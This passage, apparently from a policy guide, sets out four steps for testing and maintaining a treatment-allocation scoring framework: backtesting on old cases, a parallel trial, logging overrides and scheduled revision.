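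1. **Try it on past cases.** Officials fix the weights first, then score a random sample of old applications and some that are known to have gone badly. The sample has to be large. If the framework makes a serious mistake in 5% of applications, a random sample of 60 has about a 5% chance of containing none of them. Where the framework disagrees with the old decision, officials should look for the reason instead of assuming that the old decision was right.

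2. **Run it beside current practice.** For six months, say, officials decide as usual and record their verdicts before they see the framework's. They also record how long the scoring took and which data were missing. If half the applications lack a figure that the formula needs, the framework fails the usability demand however good its principles are. Officials should also try explaining some of its results to applicants.

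3. **Log every override.** Once the framework is in use, an official who departs from it records whether the problem was a fact, a weight or an omission. Suppose there are 80 overrides in 1,000 decisions, and 50 of them correct out-of-date survival figures. The ministry needs better data, not new weights. If another 15 involve the same unlisted feature, the form should ask about it. Reviewers should also check a random sample of decisions that nobody overrode, in case everyone missed something.

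4. **Revise it on a schedule.** Oregon reviews its whole list every two years and makes smaller corrections twice a year, according to the Oregon Health Authority's *Prioritized List Overview*. Fixed dates make it harder to change a weight to suit one applicant. The ministry should also decide in advance what would justify an earlier change, such as a 20% fall in one group's access to treatment, so that a problem like the one with blood type O doesn't have to wait two years.
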